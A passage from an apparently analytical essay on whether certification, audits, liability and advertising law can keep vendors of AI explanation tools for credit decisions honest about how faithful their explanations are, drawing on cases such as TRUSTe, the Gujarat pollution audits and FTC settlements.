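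The case for Zest AI's own tool is weaker. The company notes that the most faithful tools in the study all used SHAP, and that its own technology, which the researchers tested, extends SHAP. But one company's SHAP tool did much worse, and because the results were anonymous, readers can't tell from the study whether that tool was Zest AI's.

Zest AI also describes its methods as "assuredly not based on model approximations", meaning that, unlike LIME, they do not replace the model with a simpler one. Faculty, another AI company, warns in *Getting explainability right part 2* that SHAP and its version for decision trees rely on approximations that can mislead. The two companies can both be right, because Faculty is objecting to the usual assumption that the inputs are independent of one another. A lender with closely correlated inputs should care about Faculty's point even if it accepts Zest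 AI's.

At one point the paper treats plausibility as evidence of accuracy. It quotes Lundberg and Lee's finding that their methods showed "better consistency with human intuition" than earlier ones, and concludes that Shapley-based software gives "accurate and intuitive" explanations. But agreement with intuition supports only the claim that the explanations are intuitive.

Zest AI reports a test of the reasons its software gives for refusing applicants. The test replaces the inputs behind one stated reason with values from approved borrowers. In Zest AI's example, Marie has a 58 percent risk of default, and the main reason for her refusal is recent missed payments. Removing the missed payments lowers the risk to 27 percent. The software then generates a new list of reasons. The original reason passes if the score has improved and that reason is no longer among the main ones.

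Zest AI ran this test on one of its real credit models and published averages for eight reasons. Scores improved by 15 to 53 percent, and the reasons fell 5 to 16 places in the ranking. The improved scores are some evidence that the tool named relevant inputs, because replacing irrelevant ones would not produce large improvements. But replacing any important input with values from approved borrowers tends to improve a score. The test needed a comparison with reasons the tool had not named, similar to the lending study's comparison of named inputs with random and correlated ones. The fall in the ranking is even weaker evidence, because the tool under test also produces the new ranking. Zest AI also doesn't report the number of applicants or how often a reason failed.

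Google Cloud's documentation for its feature attribution product, Vertex Explainable AI, is more cautious. *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* tells customers that an attribution applies to one prediction and might not reflect the model's overall behaviour. The Korean edition, *Vertex Explainable AI의 제한사항*, also warns that attributions alone cannot show whether a model is fair, unbiased or of reliable quality. These warnings are useful to an engineer who reads the manual, but an applicant who gets a letter based on the same attributions will probably never see them.

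Google's tool also reports an "approximation error" with each explanation. A copy of its documentation, *Improving explanations*, suggests changing the settings if the error is above 0.05. For Integrated Gradients, the error measures how far the sum of the shares is from the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score. This catches imprecise calculations, but a low error does not mean that each input got the right share. In the earlier SHAP example, debt added 25 points to the applicant's risk and a long tenancy took off 3. If the software swapped those two figures, the total would be the same and the error would still be zero.

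Vendors' claims differ a great deal in how easily a buyer could check them.

| Claim | How a buyer could check it |
|---|---|
| Zest AI: LIME is inaccurate for machine-learning credit models | Read the lending study, which largely supports this for complex models |
| Zest AI: its stated reasons for refusals are accurate | Repeat its test on the lender's own model, with unnamed reasons for comparison |
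| Zest AI: Shapley methods are the only defensible ones | No experiment can settle this, because it depends on what an explanation is for |
| *Improving explanations*: an error above 0.05 may mean an unreliable explanation | Add up the shares, though this tests only the total |
| Kumo: the law demands path-level traceability | Read the law |
| Zest AI: models can be "fully transparent" to lenders | Ask what a lender could do with a transparent model that it could not do otherwise |

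Much advertising does not mention faithfulness. A 2024 version of Fiddler's *Explainable AI with AI Observability* offered explanations on demand, faster calculations and an "award-winning" SHAP metric. A customer could verify all of this and still not know whether the explanations accurately described how its model worked.

### Sincere mistakes

A vendor can overstate faithfulness without meaning to deceive. Its engineers can't see the true reasons for a refusal either, so they may judge the tool's explanations partly by whether they look right. Goethals and colleagues cite research in which most developers chose between conflicting explanations by arbitrary rules such as personal preference.

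Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* gives much the same advice about a feature that explains a prediction by finding similar examples. The customer has to choose which layer of the network to use for the comparison. Google recommends trying a few and picking one either by a quantitative measure, such as whether the examples belong to the same class, or by whether the results look sensible. An honest engineer who picks the layer with the most sensible-looking results will end up with more plausible explanations and may reasonably believe they are also more faithful.

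Customers can strengthen this effect by choosing the tools whose explanations seem most sensible. The vendors of those tools will then grow, take their sales as proof that the method works, and hear few complaints that might change their minds.

Some sellers do tell customers about problems that could reduce sales, as Google does in its warnings. Faculty argues that anyone who uses an approximation should measure its error, as physicists do, before relying on the result. Zest AI and the other companies in the lending study let researchers look for faults in their tools, although the promise of anonymity limited how much a bad result could hurt them.

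## Can certification tell good explanation tools from bad ones?

A small lender that cannot test an explanation tool could rely on a certifier, a third party that declares that a product or seller meets a stated standard. The certifier can hire specialists and spread the cost of one thorough test over all the tool's customers. The lender then has to judge the certifier instead of the tool.

Judging a certifier is not obviously easier than judging a tool. The financial audit, the best-known service of this kind, is itself a credence good. An auditor decides how much checking a company's accounts need and then does the checking, so she can do too little work, do too much or overcharge, as a mechanic can. Her client may be able to count the hours but can't easily tell whether she spent them on the right things.

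A bad financial audit sometimes comes to light when a company that passed its audit goes bankrupt. No similar event exposes a lender whose refusal letters give false reasons, so a careless certifier of explanation tools could stay in business for a long time.

### Why a certifier may reveal only a pass

Even an honest certifier may prefer to tell buyers very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, shows that under certain conditions a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard.

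Suppose the value of explanation tools to a lender is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Only vendors know what their own tools are worth, so lenders pay the average value they expect.

If the certifier publishes each tool's exact value, the certifier's most profitable fee is 25. Vendors with tools worth more than 50 pay the fee, and the others sell uncertified at 25, the average value of tools in the bottom half. Half the vendors pay, so the certifier earns an average of 12.5 per vendor in the market.

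Now suppose the certifier passes every tool and publishes only the pass, so lenders learn nothing about a tool's quality from its certificate. They expect a certified tool to be worth 50. If they assume that any vendor without a certificate has the worst tool, an uncertified tool sells for nothing, and every vendor will pay up to 50 for the certificate. The certifier then earns four times as much as before.

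Lenders in this example still get what they pay for on average. But quality suffers, because a vendor that improves its tool can't charge more for it. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) makes the general point that a certifier has to reveal some information to give producers a reason to invest in quality. One advantage of a seal that reveals nothing is that nobody needs to bribe the certifier.

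Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. But DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that pass/fail tests are likely to dominate a market in which sellers choose what information to provide, and that a social planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. *Coarse Grades* illustrates the difference between pass/fail and more detailed information with two American appliance labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard for low energy use, while the EnergyGuide label, mandatory for large appliances, gives the energy use and expected cost.

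However, exact figures help only buyers who can understand them. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, a certificate works by increasing the share of buyers who understand quality. If it raised that share from 20 to 40 percent in the earlier example, the better tool would bring in about 2.8, compared with 2.5 for the basic one. The better tool would then be worth selling only if developing and certifying it cost less than about 0.3 in total. A detailed report on faithfulness might inform few lenders beyond those with data scientists, and those lenders need it least.

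### Choosing among raters

A vendor that can choose its certifier can pick the one that gives the most favorable result. Skreta and Veldkamp studied this problem in credit ratings, where the issuer of an asset pays agencies to rate it. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but ratings became inflated only in the years before the financial crisis. Skreta and Veldkamp attribute the change to assets becoming more complex. Honest agencies give a simple asset nearly the same rating, so an issuer gains little by shopping around. They disagree more about a complex asset, and the issuer can publish whichever rating is highest.

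The same thing could happen with faithfulness scores. Suppose a tool's true score is 60 out of 100, and each of two honest testers is equally likely to score it 10 points too high or 10 too low. A vendor that pays both and publishes the better result will report 70 three times out of four and 50 otherwise, which averages 65. With three testers, the average rises to 67.5. If the testers' errors were only 2 points, choosing the better of two scores would add just 1 point on average.

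Explanation tools are probably among the more complex products to rate, since competent testers can disagree about which of two tools is better. If a vendor tries several testers and publishes only the best score, that score can be too high even when every tester is honest. A lender that knows vendors do this can adjust for it, but it would need to know how many testers the vendor tried.

### A seal that attracted the wrong sites

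In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among about half a million of the most visited. The measure of trustworthiness came from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up to sites with single-use email addresses, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed the programs the sites offered to check for spyware.

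| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% |
| Not certified by TRUSTe | 528,457 | 2.5% |

A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have trusted the site less. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to get it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe relied heavily on applicants' own statements about their practices, and sites paid it up to $7,999 a year. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

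TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an early version of the study appeared, replying that 12 percent of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Even if both statements are true, they don't show that the seal is reliable, because a site can correct its privacy policy and still send its users excessive email. Edelman registered an email address with one certified site and received 485 messages a week.

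A better objection is that SiteAdvisor did not test what TRUSTe certified. Edelman, who was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, concedes that its measurements match TRUSTe's rules imperfectly, but argues that ordinary users took the seal as a general sign of good practice. Certified sites also tended to be more complex and so had more ways to fail, but the result held when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

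A rival seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely, and only 3 of the 287 sites in the sample that it had certified were untrustworthy. That rate was lower than the rate for uncertified sites, but the difference was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine also had a smaller business than the careless certifier. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later closed the programme to new ones.

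A seal for explanation tools would be easy to misread in the same way. If it covered only a vendor's record-keeping, a loan officer might still take it to mean that the reasons the tool gives are true.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Companies usually pay their own certifiers. Changing that arrangement can make certifiers much more honest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) showed this in a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

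Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But most of the factories were textile plants, where a proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees, and factories paid an average of only about 24,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

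The researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories under a new system and changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per factory in the first year, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20 percent of the readings. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not which factories the colleges would visit.
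- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

They also sent the colleges to some factories that had stayed in the old system, to find out how honest it was. Auditors there reported that 7 percent of readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, were above the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent were. The auditors' readings clustered between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

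| System | Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | Colleges' readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in about 29 percent of readings. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. The same audit firms reported more honestly at reformed factories than at the others they served at the time, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors choosing the better-paid work.

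Average pollution from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cleaner waste water. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 percent. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues say this is because the regulator often cut off power or threatened closure when emissions were more than ten times the limit, but seldom when they were only slightly over.

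The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Auditors' reported readings jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own. The old system was also so bad that almost any serious reform might have improved it. Still, the regulator thought the results good enough to act on. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and academic rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the factory nor an official can.

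### What would transfer to explanation tools

Random assignment and a fixed fee would transfer most easily. A regulator or a group of lenders could collect a charge from every vendor, keep a list of qualified testers, and use a computer to assign them to tools at random. A vendor could then no longer reward a lenient tester with more work. If the scheme also published every result, vendors could no longer shop for the best score.

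The testers would all have to use the same test, though, or a vendor's score would depend on which tester it happened to get. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. A tester who has to connect a tool to a complex credit model would probably need a longer assignment too.

Back-checks are harder to copy for explanation tools. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges could put the same instrument in the same chimney and get a reading that everyone accepted as the truth. Repeating a faithfulness test can show that the first tester ran it and reported the result correctly. That would be useful, since the cheapest fraud in Gujarat was not to measure. But if the test is a poor guide to faithfulness, both testers will get the same misleading answer.

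Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative from David Rahman, in which the person paying the monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. They did not need this method because pollution varies enough by itself. It may be the better method for explanation tools. A certification scheme's organisers could give testers a model with a planted fault and pay them according to whether they noticed that a tool had missed it.

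There is also a case for having sellers buy the certificates. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that when sellers buy certification, buyers can infer from a missing certificate that the seller has something to hide. When the buyer pays for an inspection, she learns nothing unless it takes place. This argument works only if the certificate is accurate. It concerns who asks for the certificate, so a vendor could apply and pay while somebody else chose the tester.

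### What AI certificates examine

In September 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 6254, a technical specification that describes methods for meeting different groups' explainability needs. A lender could use it to work out what kind of explanation to ask for. This addresses one half of the credence problem, that buyers don't know what they need. But TS 6254 sets no minimum standard for faithfulness, so a vendor's claim to follow it doesn't show that its explanations are true to the model.

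Vendors are more likely to advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation manages its AI. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that such standards focus on organisational practices and processes, whereas a law such as the EU's AI Act targets individual AI systems. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* describes a two-stage audit. The first stage takes one or two days and mostly covers policies and documents. In the second, which takes one to three weeks, auditors interview staff and collect evidence that the organisation does what its documents describe.

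An auditor might therefore confirm that a vendor has a procedure for validating explanations and follows it. This is useful, because a vendor with no procedure is probably a worse choice. But the lender can't learn from the certificate whether the procedure would catch a tool that sorts SHAP values by size alone, a fault that some tools in the lending study appeared to have.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for the certifiers themselves. One clause, quoted in *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from India's accreditation board, NABCB, forbids them to sell clients consulting on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. This stops a certifier from approving its own advice. The certifier DQS, in *ISO 42001 Explained*, attributes a certificate's value to this kind of independence. But the company seeking the certificate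 still normally chooses and pays its certifier, as factories did in Gujarat before the reform.

The IEEE, an engineers' association, comes closer to faithfulness in IEEE 7001, its 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. The standard defines transparency as requiring information to be honest and relevant to the causes of a decision. But the levels of transparency it sets for users, investigators and other groups mostly specify what a system has to provide, such as a manual or an explanation on request. An assessor can confirm that the system provides an explanation when asked without establishing that the explanation is true.

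Britain has started with the assessors: the government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance proposed a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and, eventually, professional certification or registration for assurers. Better-trained assurers would make fewer mistakes, but the roadmap does not set a test of faithfulness, so they would still need to agree on one.

### New York City's compulsory audits

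New York City's Local Law 144 requires AI audits but leaves the audited company to arrange them. Under the law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and must publish a summary. The auditor can't be someone who helped build or use the tool, or who has a financial stake in the employer or vendor, but either company can pay the auditor's fee.

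The law prescribes a calculation, which avoids one of the problems with testing explanations. The auditor works out how often the tool selects or favourably scores people of each sex and ethnic group, and compares the rates. The law sets no pass mark, and the audit does not examine whether the tool's stated reasons are faithful.

In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do.

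The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. Like the refused borrower, a candidate who doesn't know that software rejected her is unlikely to complain about a missing audit. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

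Gujarat's regulator could at least cut off a factory's electricity, and the factories whose owners feared this most were the ones that cut pollution. Randomly assigning auditors would do little in New York while so many employers can avoid an audit altogether.

### Auditors for AI developers

Proposals for auditing the largest AI developers go further than the management certificates. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to promote independent audits of these companies. Its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposes several levels of assurance, with higher levels giving auditors deeper access to a company's systems and records.

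The paper is about safety and security rather than explanation tools. But an auditor with that kind of access could examine a developer's claim to have read its model's internal activity correctly, which a lender that rents the model cannot do. The auditor would still need a test that both sides accepted and income that did not depend on the result. A central pool would be fairly easy to set up for a handful of rich companies. Random assignment would be harder, because it protects nobody if only two or three firms can do the work and each hopes the same developers will hire it for something else.

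## Can liability for false claims keep sellers honest?

In the laboratory, liability kept sellers honest because software blocked insufficient treatments. In law, liability means responsibility for harm or false claims, and a court or regulator can act only after someone discovers the problem. A vendor therefore has reason to fear the law only if someone is likely enough to discover the problem and the vendor would then have to pay enough.

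### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a vendor can earn an extra G by overstating how faithful its explanations are. There is a chance p that somebody proves the overstatement, in which case the vendor pays a penalty P. If the vendor cares only about money, it will overstate when

G > p × P

If a vendor gains $1 million from a false claim and has a 5 percent chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $20 million to make the false claim unprofitable on average. A penalty equal to the gain would leave the vendor with an average profit of $950,000.

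Few start-ups could pay $20 million. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell explained that people who cannot pay full damages have no reason to worry about the part beyond their means, so they take too little care. A vendor with $3 million in assets can lose at most $3 million, however large the judgment, so its expected loss at a 5 percent chance of detection is $150,000. Deterring this vendor would require a chance of detection above one in three. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could identify careless vendors and charge them more, but an insurer would find faithfulness as hard to judge as a lender does.

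To prove that a vendor's tool puts false reasons in refusal letters, an applicant or regulator must first suspect a letter, then someone must get access to the model, and an expert must show that the stated reasons were wrong. If the chances of these steps are 20, 50 and 50 percent, the chance of all three is 5 percent.

Even 20 percent may be too high for the first step, because a false reason seldom causes a visible failure and the person it harms is usually not the vendor's customer. But a vendor usually runs the same code for all its clients, so a single discovery can reveal false reasons in thousands of letters. A former employee may also know about a fault that no outsider would find.

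### Advertising cases about AI performance

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main American law against deceptive business practices. In 2025 it finalised settlements with three companies over claims about how well their AI worked.

| Company and product | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliVision, facial recognition | Zero gender or racial bias; trained on millions of faces | No evidence for the first claim; the training images showed about 100,000 people, plus computer-made variants | No claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing |
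| accessiBe, website plug-in | Makes any website meet a set of accessibility guidelines | Some customers' sites did not meet them; reviews that looked independent were not | $1 million; no such claim without evidence |
| Workado, detector of AI-written text | 98 percent accurate | 53 percent accurate on general text | No claims about effectiveness without evidence; notice to customers |

An advertiser in the United States needs adequate evidence for a factual claim before making it. The FTC therefore did not have to measure IntelliVision's bias, because it could allege that the company had no support for claiming "zero" bias. This rule suits credence goods well because if a vendor advertises accurate reasons for refusals, the FTC can ask to see its tests without finding out the true reasons for any refusal.

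A vendor could answer that its explanations are faithful under some definition. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, addressed a similar point in a separate statement on the IntelliVision case. If a company uses an ambiguous word like "bias" without defining it, he wrote, the company must be able to support every reasonable meaning that customers might give it. By that reasoning, a vendor that promises "the reasons" for a decision would need evidence for more than the one quantity its software computes.

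The Workado case resembles a problem from the lending study. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company's model could accurately classify only academic writing, but its customers mostly submitted marketing text. A vendor of LIME explanations would make the same mistake if it tested them on a logistic regression and then advertised them for neural networks. The proposed order required Workado to describe its evidence on the same web page as the claim, so that a competitor or sceptical customer could examine it.

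The buyers in the accessiBe case were in much the same position as a lender. They bought the plug-in to meet a standard, and people with disabilities suffered if it failed.

But in all three cases a tester had something to check the product against. Somebody knows who wrote a text or whose face is in a photograph, and the accessibility guidelines are a published list of technical criteria. For a lender's explanations, by contrast, the FTC would have to argue about which tests count as competent and reliable. Zest AI, for example, could point to its published test of refusal reasons, and the dispute would be about whether that test was good enough.

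The penalties were also small by the deterrence formula. If the chance of detection is 5 percent, a $1 million payment deters only gains below $50,000. The FTC's announcements of the other two settlements mention no payment. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can seek up to $53,088 for each later violation of Workado's order, so a penalty of $20 million would take 377 violations. Workado also has to send the FTC compliance reports, which makes a second offence easier to detect, so it has more to fear than a company that has never had such an order.

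Another settlement, reached in 2024, required the scanner company Evolv to offer clients a way out of their contracts. Evolv had said its scanners could detect weapons while ignoring harmless items such as laptops. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) recounts the FTC's allegations that Evolv helped design a third-party test report and removed negative findings from it, without disclosing either. The same remedy would suit buyers of explanation tools, since a lender that has built a vendor's software into its credit system might value a way out of its contract more than a share of a fine. Evolv also faced an investigation by the financial regulator and lawsuits from shareholders.

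None of these cases was about explanations. DLA Piper (2026) counts three cases that the FTC filed over deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026, against Workado, Air AI and Growth Cave, and none of those was about explanations either. There seems to be no public FTC case about whether an explanation was true to the model.

### The FTC's proposed policy of 2026

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that earlier cases mostly concerned claims about what AI could do, whereas the proposal concerns AI that pursues goals its users don't know about. The proposal mainly targets companies that steer outputs towards an undisclosed ideology, and state laws that might push them to do so. Comments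 closed on 31 July, and no final version seems to have appeared.

The proposal could cover some of the manipulation that Goethals and colleagues describe. A provider that secretly sets its software to show only convenient reasons is steering outputs towards a goal that readers would not expect. It is uncertain whether the FTC would treat this as deception, partly because the applicant who reads the reasons did not buy the tool.

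Under the proposal, unfaithful explanations are not deceptive in themselves if the errors come from technical limits. This should not protect a vendor that advertises accuracy it has never tested, because the older rule about evidence still applies.

Companies could avoid liability for steering by disclosing it, but Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) notes that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service would not be enough. The disclosure would have to be prominent enough to change what the company's other marketing leads people to expect. If the FTC took the same view of faithfulness, a vendor could not promise "full transparency" on its home page and disclose the limitations only in the technical manual.

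The agency's willingness to bring such cases is hard to predict. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* describes how Ferguson opposed a settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, and later had it cancelled. He objected to punishing a developer for what its customers might do with a general tool. But under his chairmanship the agency also finalised the orders against accessiBe and Workado for their own false or unsupported claims. In September 2026 he said it was not yet time for new AI laws and that the FTC would enforce the existing ones. A case against a vendor for its own false claim about faithfulness would fit that approach better than a case over a lender's misuse of the vendor's tool.

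### The accuracy figures sold to Texas hospitals

State attorneys general can bring similar cases. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, meaning that the software almost never produced seriously wrong or misleading text. At least four large Texas hospitals used the product. The Texas attorney general concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and settled with it in September 2024.

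The advertised rate would have been very hard to establish. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, a tester who checked 300,000 summaries would still have a 5 percent chance of finding no severe errors. To support the claim at the usual 95 percent confidence level, Pieces would therefore have needed to define "severe" and check about 300,000 summaries without finding a single severe error.

According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), the settlement requires Pieces, for five years, either to state what any advertised measure of its outputs means and how it calculated the figure, or to hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. The company also has to tell customers about known risks and limitations. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that customers must receive whatever documentation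 they reasonably need to understand an output and watch for patterns of inaccuracy.

The first of these duties would work well for explanation tools. A vendor that advertised "95 percent fidelity" would have to say which inputs it changed, what it replaced them with, and whose model it ran the test on. Most loan officers could not evaluate the answer, but a competitor or a bank's data scientist could. The auditor option is less reassuring, because Pieces chooses and pays the auditor.

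The settlement is a weak deterrent. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* reports that Pieces paid nothing, although a breach of its promises would count as initial evidence that it had broken the state's consumer law. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. Because there was no trial, no court decided how to measure that rate.

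### What a contract could promise

A lender can write a promise that the tool's explanations are faithful into its contract with the vendor, without waiting for a regulator. This promise is a warranty, and the vendor owes damages if it is untrue. In American law, a specific factual statement made during a sale can also become a warranty, even if nobody uses that word, but general praise such as "trusted insights" usually doesn't.

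Software contracts often exclude liability for much of what the sales staff said. A typical contract disclaims every warranty it does not list and replaces all earlier statements with the written text. It also excludes indirect losses and caps damages, often at the previous year's fees. Suppose a lender pays $60,000 a year and discovers that 10,000 letters gave applicants false reasons for its decisions. If it costs $20 to investigate and replace each letter, the lender loses $200,000 and recovers at most $60,000. Courts often refuse to apply such a cap to deliberate fraud, but then the lender has to prove that the vendor knew its explanations were wrong, and many vendors probably don't know.

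A promise that "explanations are accurate" would be little use even without a cap, because the two sides could argue forever about what it meant. A checkable warranty would promise the result of a test. Using the methods of the lending study, it might say:

- The promise covers one named version of the lender's model and lapses when the lender retrains it, until the vendor repeats the test.
- The vendor states how its software fills in missing inputs and how it sorts the results.
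- A tester whom both sides accept draws 1,000 refused applicants at random. Among applicants who closely match them on the four named inputs, the model accepts no more than 10 percent.
- Changing the four named inputs lowers the predicted risk by more than changing four closely correlated ones.
- If the tool fails, the vendor refunds the year's fees and pays for corrected letters, and the cap does not apply.

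The 10 percent limit is my own choice. It would have separated the best tools from the poor ones on the complex models in the lending study. With 1,000 applicants, the sampling error would be roughly two percentage points.

A warranty like this lowers the penalty needed to deter false claims because it raises the chance of detection. If the test would catch an overstatement nine times out of ten, the penalty for a $1 million gain only has to exceed about $1.1 million, and refunds to customers could come close to that. A small vendor could afford to honor such a warranty, but it could never pay a $20 million judgment.

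The warranty would still cover only what the test measures. A vendor might tune its tool to pass the test, and a tool that passes might miss the true reasons for a refusal. Small lenders may also lack the bargaining power to get such terms, and a lender that only wants a document for its files has no reason to ask for them. The applicant is not a party to the contract and usually could not enforce it.

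### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Under product liability, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet. It exempts free software that people develop or supply outside a business. But a vendor that builds the free SHAP code into a product it sells is liable for defects anywhere in that product.

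Two of its rules would make false explanations easier to prove. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make her case plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. And if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant shows that this is likely. The company may then try to prove otherwise. It cannot use a contract to escape this liability.

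These rules are close to what a refused loan applicant would need, but the directive does not cover her kind of loss. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and to data that people do not use for work. It excludes purely financial loss, and according to its preamble, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves. The lender cannot claim either, because only individuals can.

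If a hospital's AI recommends the wrong drug and a false explanation persuades the doctor to prescribe it, a patient injured by the drug could have a case against the company that made the explanation tool. She would have to show that the explanation contributed to the injury, and the company would blame the recommendation or the doctor.

The company might also argue that an explanation is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against an Austrian newspaper reader who had followed printed advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held, under the old rules, that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An explanation tool is different because the fault lies in the software that computes the explanation, and I think a court would probably accept this distinction. No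 court has yet had the chance to decide the question under the new directive.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove and could have helped victims of discrimination. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. A refused applicant in Europe must therefore rely mainly on national law and on lending and data protection rules.

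### Two objections to liability

One objection is that liability could punish the vendors that disclose most. Publishing a fidelity score gives a vendor's opponents a number to attack, which calling the product "award-winning" does not. Workado can comply with its order by making no claims about accuracy. Internal tests carry a similar risk, because a claimant's lawyer would first ask for a record of failures. After a few lawsuits, vendors might publish less, test less and stop taking part in studies like FinRegLab's.

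How serious this problem is depends on what the law punishes. The Texas settlement requires Pieces to explain its figures and not misstate them, but not to achieve any particular error rate. A regulator could go further and protect any vendor that publishes its method and complete results, even if researchers later find a better method. Requiring evidence before a claim is made also gives vendors a reason to test. In Europe, a vendor without test records would struggle to rebut a presumption that its product was defective. Vendors could still keep their claims vague, and stopping that would require buyers to treat vague claims as a bad sign.

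The other objection is that courts have no accepted measure of faithfulness. In a case like the earlier example with two identical columns, two experts could contradict each other and both be right under their own definitions. If courts make mistakes, honest vendors will sometimes lose too. Let q be the chance that an honest vendor has to pay the penalty. Overstating then pays when

G > (p − q) × P

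because only the difference between the two risks rewards honesty. If q is 1 percent and p is still 5, the penalty for a $1 million gain has to exceed $25 million instead of $20 million. If courts cannot tell honest vendors from dishonest ones at all, p equals q and no penalty is large enough.

This is a strong argument against asking a court whether one respectable method is more faithful than another. It is weaker in cases that don't depend on how faithfulness is defined. A court can establish that a letter cited an input the model never received, that a vendor advertised accuracy without testing it, or that a tool did no better than picking four inputs at random. Liability could therefore deter vendors from selling the worst tools even if courts never decide what a perfect explanation would be.

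Courts already decide difficult technical disputes about medical treatment, often by asking what a competent doctor would have done. They could ask what a competent vendor would have done. But a standard based on ordinary practice protects people only if that practice is good, and the lending study gives reason to doubt that vendors' practice is.

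## Can reputation and second opinions do the work?

Few buyers will ever sue a vendor. Most instead ask who else uses the product and avoid firms with a bad reputation. In the early 1980s, economists explained why this often works for goods that customers can judge after using them.

### What a seller has to lose

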